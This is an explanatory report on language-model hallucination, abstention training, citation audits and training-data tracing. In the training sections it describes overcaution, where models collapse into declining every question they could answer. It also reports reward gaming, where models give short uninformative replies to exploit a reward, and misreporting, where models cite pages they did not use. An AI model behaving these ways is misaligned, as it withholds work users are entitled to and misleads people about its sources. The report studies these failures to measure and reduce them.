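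Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how models decide whether to answer or abstain, using ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it computes a raw score for every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

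When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable question 81% of the time on average. But the margin was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which means the models leaned towards answering those.

Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network to find out which ones produce the margin. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while adding pressure either to open every gate or to close every gate. A component promotes answering if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and abstaining if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. Most gates followed the pressure, and in the median model only about 5% of components mattered. Those that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote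 abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

Amplifying the late components even a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered. Training a small classifier on those components' activity worked better. It led to the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than using the margin did, and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The gains carried over to tests the classifier hadn't seen and also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

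This is good evidence that models carry information they fail to use, but weaker evidence about facts they forgot or never learned. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a document that did not contain the answer. Such questions may leave different traces in a model than a question about a real birthday it never saw.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use these signals or to ignore them. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show the second case in *KARL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, while abstentions fell from 6% to none.

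The obvious alternative is to penalize errors in the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. The model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one, where λ serves the same purpose as L. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on puzzles in which it had to work out which of five to seven islanders always lie and which always tell the truth.

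With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned to tell them apart.

The same method worked less well on harder competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then declined about a third of the problems. A penalty of λ = 1 seems a better trade-off, because it cut wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered right answers only from 88.6% to 87.6%.

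Each of these models has one fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with λ given in the prompt, as open rubrics would ideally require. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

They also tried passing each problem from the most cautious model to progressively less cautious ones until one answered. On the mathematics problems, this got 90% right with 1.58 queries on average, nearly matching a majority vote over 16 answers. However, the least cautious model never abstains, so errors rose back to 10%. Leaving it out gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, hardly better than the λ = 1 model alone.

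A program can check answers in mathematics, but open-ended writing needs another standard for what counts as an error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses web pages as that standard. Its method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, gathers up to ten pages for each training question in advance. When the model responds, a search program picks the most relevant passages, and a second language model checks the response for contradictions with them. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 if it finds none. The pages are used only to grade answers during training, and the finished model answers without them.

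An "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. A second term, the KL penalty, keeps the model from saying it every time by penalising changes from its original behaviour. The model can then get the reward with the least change by keeping right answers and replacing wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues set the KL penalty too low, the model exploited the reward by giving short, uninformative responses.

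With a suitable setting, the method worked well on Qwen3-8B:

- On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%.
- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.
- In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The biographies are the most encouraging result, because the model mostly dropped false claims and kept the true ones. It also hadn't lost knowledge. When Chen and colleagues made it guess on PopQA, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Its average score on ten tests of general ability was 62.2, compared with 61.6 before.

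Still, even when allowed to decline, the trained model answered 27% of PopQA questions wrong and 18% right, and abstained on the other 55%. The grader also gives full reward to a false claim if none of the pages addresses it.

### Collapse into constant refusal

A penalty can also make a model decline too often. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the model trained with λ = 20 ended up declining every puzzle. The model trained with λ = 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only 10% by step 300.

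Gao and colleagues trace the problem to how common training methods compare answers. The model produces a group of responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer, so abstaining scores above average. The model learns to abstain before it has had much chance to learn what it could answer. Once every response is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

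Their remedy, KARL, changes the reward according to whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is, the model earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If none is, it earns 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use the plain right-or-wrong reward, so that the model practises answering. In the second, all of them use the new reward.

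The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 3 to the published percentages.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, model told it may abstain | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
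| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL reduces errors by 38.6 percentage points and raises accuracy by 4 points compared with the untrained model. Its accuracy is nearly 14 points lower than that of the model trained only to be right. KARL scores higher than the fixed rewards when the penalty for an error is 1, but lower when the penalty is 3. On Qwen2.5-7B, the other model tested, the fixed rewards score higher even at a penalty of 1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on both models because they use a different measure, which lowers the score for heavy abstention.

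I suspect KARL's higher error rate comes from how it defines knowledge. It counts a question as known if at least one response in the group is right, even by luck. The reward then penalizes abstaining on that question, even though the model may get it wrong most of the time.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, give a more general account of the collapse. If the model answers a question with probability a, the training signal that would change a is proportional to a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The KL penalty's pull back towards answering has the same factor, so it fades at the same time.

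The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average and the model decides whether to answer hard and easy questions in the same way, so that learning to decline hard ones makes it decline easy ones too. A developer may not notice, because the average reward rises from a negative number to zero, which looks like progress.

Che and colleagues produced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer, and within ten training steps its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept most of its knowledge. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a larger model, of 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for roughly 6,000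 steps and then partly recovered.

They found another fault in a popular training method, GRPO, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If one response in a group of 64 is a wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, this division makes the size of the penalty irrelevant. A developer who sets a penalty of 9, intending a confidence threshold of 90%, gets a threshold of 50% once the model rarely answers.

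The repair they propose takes abstention out of training altogether. The model must always answer and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term rewards honest confidence. After training, the developer picks a threshold for the intended use and withholds answers below it. Changing the penalty then means changing one number, with no retraining.

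The weight α must be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and honestly reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0. With α = 2, the honest attempt scores 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still scores 1.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The idea looks promising to me, but the evidence is thin. Che and colleagues tested one family of models on short questions, in a mix designed to trigger the collapse. They used a separate probe to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so we don't yet know whether a model could learn to state that confidence reliably in words.

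### What current models do

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has the largest public record of whether commercial models abstain when they do not know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. The models had no search or other tools and were instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong.

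The main measure is the net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, rather than the share of all its answers that are wrong.

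The first results were poor. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. General ability did not predict reliability well. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, did better on this test than several newer models that beat it on most other tests.

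A year later the scores were much higher. The 1 November 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two versions use different question sets, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 is not an exact measure of progress. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions can't explain the rise. But Jackson and colleagues had picked the original questions partly because 2025 models did badly on them, which lowered those models' scores.

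Leaked questions don't seem to explain it either. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the others private. Across 86 models, scores on the two groups differed by 0.2 points on average.

Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the most of any model. Its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong. That is roughly 69% of the 32% it didn't get right, so when it lacked a correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Carbon's hallucination rate was only 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon got fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors.

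Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On these figures, they tie at a penalty of about 0.5, and Carbon scores higher above that. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the prompt stated such a penalty, but the earlier experiments give little reason to expect this.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low rate alone isn't enough, since a program that always abstains has a rate of zero. Argon didn't have one of the three highest net scores, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right. But it got at most 4% of them wrong, though they were hard and it answered without search. No model in the 2025 results came close to that.

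### A forecast from 2023

Hallucinations were not largely eliminated by 2025, although Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, had predicted in June 2023 that they would be. In November 2025, 33 of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones, despite a clear instruction to abstain when unsure. The test was hard, and models make fewer errors on the questions that most people ask.

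The forecast looks more accurate a year after its deadline, though only for some models. Carbon gets about one question in twenty wrong on a test designed to be difficult, which a generous judge might accept as "largely eliminated" for short factual questions. Fable 5.1, two places lower in the same ranking, gets more than one in five wrong.

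## Answering from documents and citing them

Web search solves much of the problem with short factual questions. GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA test correctly from memory, while its reasoning version reached 95.1% with web search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes this as close to the highest possible score, since about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong.

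Longer answers are harder to get right. When Fan and colleagues asked language models for cited answers about law, medicine and research, and for working code, the best system with search still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks when Walter Pell, a retired land surveyor, was born and what he worked on. (Pell and the pages about him are invented.) The model first writes a search query. If it searches for "Walter Pell born" and leaves out "surveyor", it may get pages about a cricketer of the same name.

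A search program then finds and ranks passages. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a typical setup. They split Wikipedia into 100-token passages and put the article's title in front of each. For every question, a keyword search picked 30 passages, and a neural network reranked them and kept the top five. Either stage can drop the passage that has the answer. Ranking by relevance also does little to keep out an unreliable website whose text happens to match the query.

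If no passage has the answer, the model should report that. As Nguyen and colleagues found, it may lean towards answering anyway.

Next, the software places the passages in the context window. A passage that begins "He was born on 4 March" is no use if the sentence before it was about Pell's brother. Some pages can't be retrieved in full. Fan and colleagues found that models couldn't open PDF files from the links their searches returned, although many research papers are mainly available as PDFs.

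The model may then misread the text it has when it writes its answer. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the right paper, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. Models make such errors even when given the right text. On the part of Google's FACTS benchmark that tests this, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. A model's parametric knowledge can also override the passage, for instance when the model gives a birthday it learned in training.

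The last step is to attach citations. Some systems write them along with the text, while others write the whole answer first and then search for pages that match it. A citation found this way can't show where the answer came from, because the answer was written before the search.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that later audits have adopted or adapted:

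- Citation recall is the share of statements about the outside world that their citations, taken together, fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. A citation that supports only part of a sentence still counts if the sentence's citations jointly support all of it and none does so alone.

Suppose the system finds three pages about Pell. Page A, a newspaper profile, gives his birthday and mentions that he later taught at a college. Page B, a history of the Corrie Dam, names him as the dam's surveyor. Page C, a society newsletter, credits him with the dam's access road and puts his retirement in 2001. The system then writes four sentences.

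| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell was born on 4 March 1941. | A, B | Yes, by A | 1 of 2 |
| He surveyed the Corrie Dam and its access road. | B, C | Yes, by B and C together | 2 of 2 |
| He retired in 1999. | C | No, C gives 2001 | 0 of 1 |
| He later taught at a college. | None | No | None to count |

Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The last sentence agrees with page A, but it fails on recall because it has no link.

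A system could raise its recall by citing all three pages after every sentence. In this example recall would rise to 75%, but only 4 of the 12 citations would count, so precision would fall to 33%.

### Whether the model used the page

A cited page can support a model's statement even if the model didn't rely on it. The model may have learned the answer in training and then cited a page that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it.

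Whether a model used the cited page or its memory matters little when the reader can find the birthday on that page, but it matters more when the page changes. If a hospital lowers a dose in its guideline, a model that relies on the guideline will give the new dose. A model that answers from memory will give the old dose and may still cite the guideline, which no longer supports it. Wallat and colleagues also point to law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader can't easily check an answer against them.

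Faithful and unfaithful citations look identical in the output, so telling them apart requires an experiment, such as altering the evidence. If a model answers 4 March and cites page A, a researcher can change the date on that page to 9 March and ask again. If the model still answers 4 March and cites page A, it didn't get the date from that page.

Wallat and colleagues instead planted text where it should not attract a citation:

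1. Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents, answered real search questions with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to another passage without any factual context.
3. The model answered the same question again, with the altered passage in its context.
4. They counted how often it now cited that passage for the phrase.

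The model did so for 12% of random passages, 57% of passages it had predicted to be relevant but had not cited, and 55% of passages it had cited for something else. The phrase alone is not evidence of anything, so the model was evidently matching words.

In 57% of cases, a planted phrase drew a citation to a passage that already looked relevant. This figure doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized, so Wallat and colleagues overstate the result when their abstract describes a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. Their set-up also made the model write each answer without citations before rewriting it with them, which may encourage matching after the fact. They tested only one model, in a compressed form. Still, the experiment is good evidence that post-rationalization happens, and an audit of citation precision would not detect it.

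### Audits from 2023 to 2025

Liu and colleagues carried out the first audit of generative search engines in early 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Human annotators found that, on average, 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

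Answers that annotators found more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines copied closely from web pages, which makes the citations accurate but often leaves the question unanswered. The comparison covered only four engines, which is too few to settle this.

Medical answers were no better supported two years later. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with SourceCheckup, a program that splits each answer into statements and compares them with the cited sources. The test covered 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and doctors independently checked the results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support from the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search,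 about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were.

The largest audit of AI answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They assessed more than 3,000 responses in total, according to the companion BBC/EBU toolkit.

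beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 45% of AI assistants' responses had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of responses, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing. Because a response with correct facts could fail for missing attribution, the 45% figure is not a hallucination rate.

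The results were somewhat better than those of a BBC study from February 2025. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered an EBU event, still gave the 2025 figures, which can't show how the newer assistants perform.

### Invented references and real ones that do not fit

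A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Search reduces the first problem much more than the second.

HalluHard measures the two separately. Each of its 950 opening questions starts a conversation in which a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. In law, medicine and research, the tested model must give a citation for each factual claim. A judging program splits the answers into single claims, searches for each cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists and has the details given, and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. The programming questions rarely call for citations, so there the judge looks for invented packages, functions and the like.

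The table shows the failure rates on research questions.

| Model | Reference wrong or invented | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

At least 22.5% of the claims from Claude with search cited a genuine source that didn't support them, as did at least 45.2% of those from GPT-5.2-thinking. These minimums assume that every claim with a bad reference also failed on content. Fan and colleagues observe that GPT cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedias. The models couldn't open PDFs, so GPT often cited papers whose details it couldn't check. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore come from the lack of a tool for opening PDFs, which developers can add.

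Search didn't always reduce hallucination. On legal questions, GPT-5.2-thinking hallucinated in 33.5% of claims without search and 35.6% with it. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation.

Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics, so people asking everyday questions should see fewer errors. They also tested models from late 2025, which newer ones have replaced.

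Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked only whether links exist. They counted a link as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy. By this test, ten systems from 2025 invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. Rao and colleagues call these estimates conservative, but some of the links may have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

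The group included two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Google's agent gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent might cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect how it works.

Biomedical agents running on newer open models rarely invented sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations and found about 35 invented identifiers, or 0.7%. GLM-5.1 was the exception, with 15.3% of its identifiers failing the check. Most of these were clinical-trial numbers that it supplied from memory.

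*OpenBioRQ* warns that the 0.7% alone would make the citations look excellent, even though a real paper may have nothing to do with the claim. It calls this a wrong-paper citation. GLM-5.1 checked for these by reading the title and abstract of each cited record. This method can wrongly reject a good citation because an abstract omits most of a paper's details. GLM-5.1 was also one of the models under test.

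### Where research agents go wrong

A research agent is often several agents in a chain, and each can introduce errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open systems. In a typical system, a searcher extracts or summarises passages from web pages, a researcher turns them into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report.

They judged each agent only against the material it received. If a researcher agent misstates a date and the orchestrator copies it faithfully, the error belongs to the researcher. They distinguished four faults:

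- The sentence goes beyond the input (hallucination).
- It relies on input that had no citation.
- It drops a citation that the input had.
- It keeps some of the necessary citations but not all.

Agents that handled one document at a time did best. In MS-Agent, only 0.9% of sentences in single-page summaries were faulty. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher summarized all the pages from a search together, and 62.0% of its sentences were faulty. The rate was 70.8% for AI-Q's researcher and 30.9% for its orchestrator.

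Yet the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. This is possible because much of what the other agents write never reaches the report. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes, so nearly three-fifths of all errors in the final reports were citation mistakes by the orchestrator. In those cases the orchestrator had the information in its input but failed to correctly record where it came from. Such mistakes seem easier to fix than hallucinations.

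The exact shares are uncertain because Hirsch and colleagues used only 20 research tasks and had a language model classify the errors. On a sample of 50 sentences, the model's labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

### Remedies and their measured effects

A citation helps catch an error only if someone checks the source. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Much of the checking therefore has to happen before the answer reaches the user.

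Rao and colleagues gave models a program that tests whether a link opens and, if not, whether a web archive has a copy. The models could then replace bad links before answering. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, another breakdown in the paper classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 0.6%. The program also couldn't classify 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits, though most of these links were live. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

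**Citing quotations.** If a model quotes the words it relies on, ordinary software can check that they appear in the source. In the closest test of this approach, Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator raw snippets from the sources instead of another agent's notes and told it to avoid uncited information. Citation recall rose by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7, with no loss in report quality. A verbatim quotation can still mislead out of context, as happened with 3.8% of AI-Q's snippets and 6.4% of MS-Agent's.

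A second model can compare every claim with its source and send back those the source doesn't support. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for this approach in medicine, where a long answer may contain many separate claims and one wrong dose can do harm. The result depends on the checker's accuracy. HalluHard's judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

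Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 300 of them unsupported, and a second model checks them, judging both supported and unsupported claims correctly 88% of the time. The checker catches 264 unsupported claims, misses 36, and wrongly rejects 84 supported ones. Of the 652 claims that pass, 5.5% are unsupported, down from 30%. This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, but two similar models may misread the same passage in the same way.

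**Rewarding citations in training.** Developers can also reward a model during reinforcement learning when its citations support its claims. The idea dates back at least to 2022, when Menick and colleagues published work on teaching models to support their answers with verified quotes. The correlation that Liu and colleagues found suggests that a model can score well on citation precision by copying sentences from web pages, whether or not they answer the question, so the reward must also cover usefulness. Chen and colleagues needed a similar safeguard when they rewarded a model for not contradicting web pages, which is a weaker requirement than support from a cited page.

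Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for legal work that contains a material hallucination, meaning an error, judged against the task's source documents, that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Three language models grade each piece of work, which must also meet every criterion. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, supplied the 120 private tasks, which cover 24 areas of practice.

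On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the top score, 20.8%. Hallucinations explain little of the low score. The model averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four over the whole test, and met 94.4% of the individual criteria. But a task can have many criteria. One that LawNext describes, a review of contracts for a $458 million acquisition, has 57. A model with an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 57 less than 4% of the time.

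The rule matters more for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. It met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any model in the top fifteen, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. It would have beaten Astra for Law if the test had counted only the criteria. Changing the score doesn't itself make any model more accurate, so it helps only if buyers choose differently or developers train for it, which is the change Kalai and colleagues want from tests in general.

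### What a correct citation leaves open

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Citation precision and recall address the first two. An answer can be false despite perfect scores on both, because the source itself may be wrong. If the newspaper misprinted Pell's birthday, the system can quote and cite it accurately and still give the wrong date.

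A second citation doesn't necessarily add evidence either. If a local history site copied the date from the newspaper, an answer that cites both has only one independent source. To detect this, a system would have to trace where each page got its information, which neither measure tests.

Even when every citation in an answer is accurate, the sources may not be a fair sample of what people have written, and a reader may not discover this by checking the links. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, examined which publishers four AI tools cite in answers about current affairs. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the most widely used news source in the UK, according to City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources*. Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of answers. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers and the Telegraph in 4%. Some publishers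 have licensing agreements with AI companies and others try to block them, so the choice of sources may depend partly on contracts.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link each key claim to specific evidence and show where sources contradict each other. If the newspaper gives Pell's birthday as 4 March and a parish register gives 14 March, the agent would report both dates with their sources. The reader might then trust the register, or at least know the date is in doubt.

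## Tracing an answer back to the training data

When a model answers from knowledge stored in its weights, nothing inside it records where the answer came from. For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages, going through the set twice. Every passage slightly changed the same weights, and the training process did not record which passage made which change.

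A model's answer about a well-known fact may draw on thousands of training documents. Even when a fact appears only once in the training data, the answer depends on other documents, from which the model learned the language and what kind of answer to expect.

### Searching for the same words

The simplest way to look for an answer's source is to search the training text for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

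Reading all of that for each answer would take far too long, so the system uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that follows each position. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the system looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in the list. The longest match is the opening it shares with one of the two neighbouring entries. The system repeats this from every token, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and fetches up to ten documents for each.

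If the language model OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open a web page from the training data that has the same words. Finding such matches took an average of 4.5 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens, on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast disks.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. The search doesn't use the model's weights, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed the sentence. The researchers tested whether the documents were relevant, and a language model rated the top one 1.82 on average on a scale from 0 to 3, but they didn't test whether the model that wrote the answer had learned anything from it.

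Text matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where every new name breaks the match. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on 7-token snippets but fell far behind on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

Searching by meaning can get around this. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model designed to let users trace its output to its input, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. For the training data, software searches 11 billion chunks of text for those closest in meaning to the output, according to Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining*. That post calls the results the documents that shaped the output, but such a search can establish only that they resemble it, which is how Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable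 Language Models* describes them. These are the developer's own claims, and the company has left a full evaluation of the tracing to later work.

### Estimating a document's influence

Retraining a model without a document would give better evidence of what that document contributed, but nobody can afford to do this for every document in a large corpus. Influence functions instead use the already trained model to estimate the effect of removing a document. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) first applied it to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters.

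Let z be one of N training passages, and let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer. Removing z changes f by roughly

Δf ≈ (1/N) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on the passage, which is high when the model predicts the passage badly. ∇L(z) lists how fast this loss would rise as each weight increases, and ∇f lists the corresponding rates for the answer. H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average loss over all the training text curves as the weights change.

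The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, is needed because the rest of the training text constrains some weights more than others. Removing a passage removes its pull on the weights, which then shift until the pulls of the remaining passages balance. Suppose a model has two weights and the passage pulled equally on both, with ∇L(z) = (−1, −1). If the curvature is 100 for the first weight and 2 for the second, they shift by −0.01/N and −0.5/N. If the answer depends equally on both weights, nearly all of the effect comes through the second.

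For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. It may not have an inverse, since many settings of the weights can fit the training text equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced it with a related matrix that always has an inverse once they add a small constant along its diagonal. They also treated each layer separately, ignored some types of weights, and built each layer's part of the matrix from much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these tables have about three million entries in total, instead of a trillion.

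The remaining problem is computing ∇L(z) for every passage, which for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues shared this computation among many questions and scanned at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the corpus. They acknowledge that they probably missed some of the most influential passages.

The influence they did find was widely spread. On their scale, a passage scores 1 if adding another copy of it to the training text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. When they looked closely at eight questions, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many passages together.

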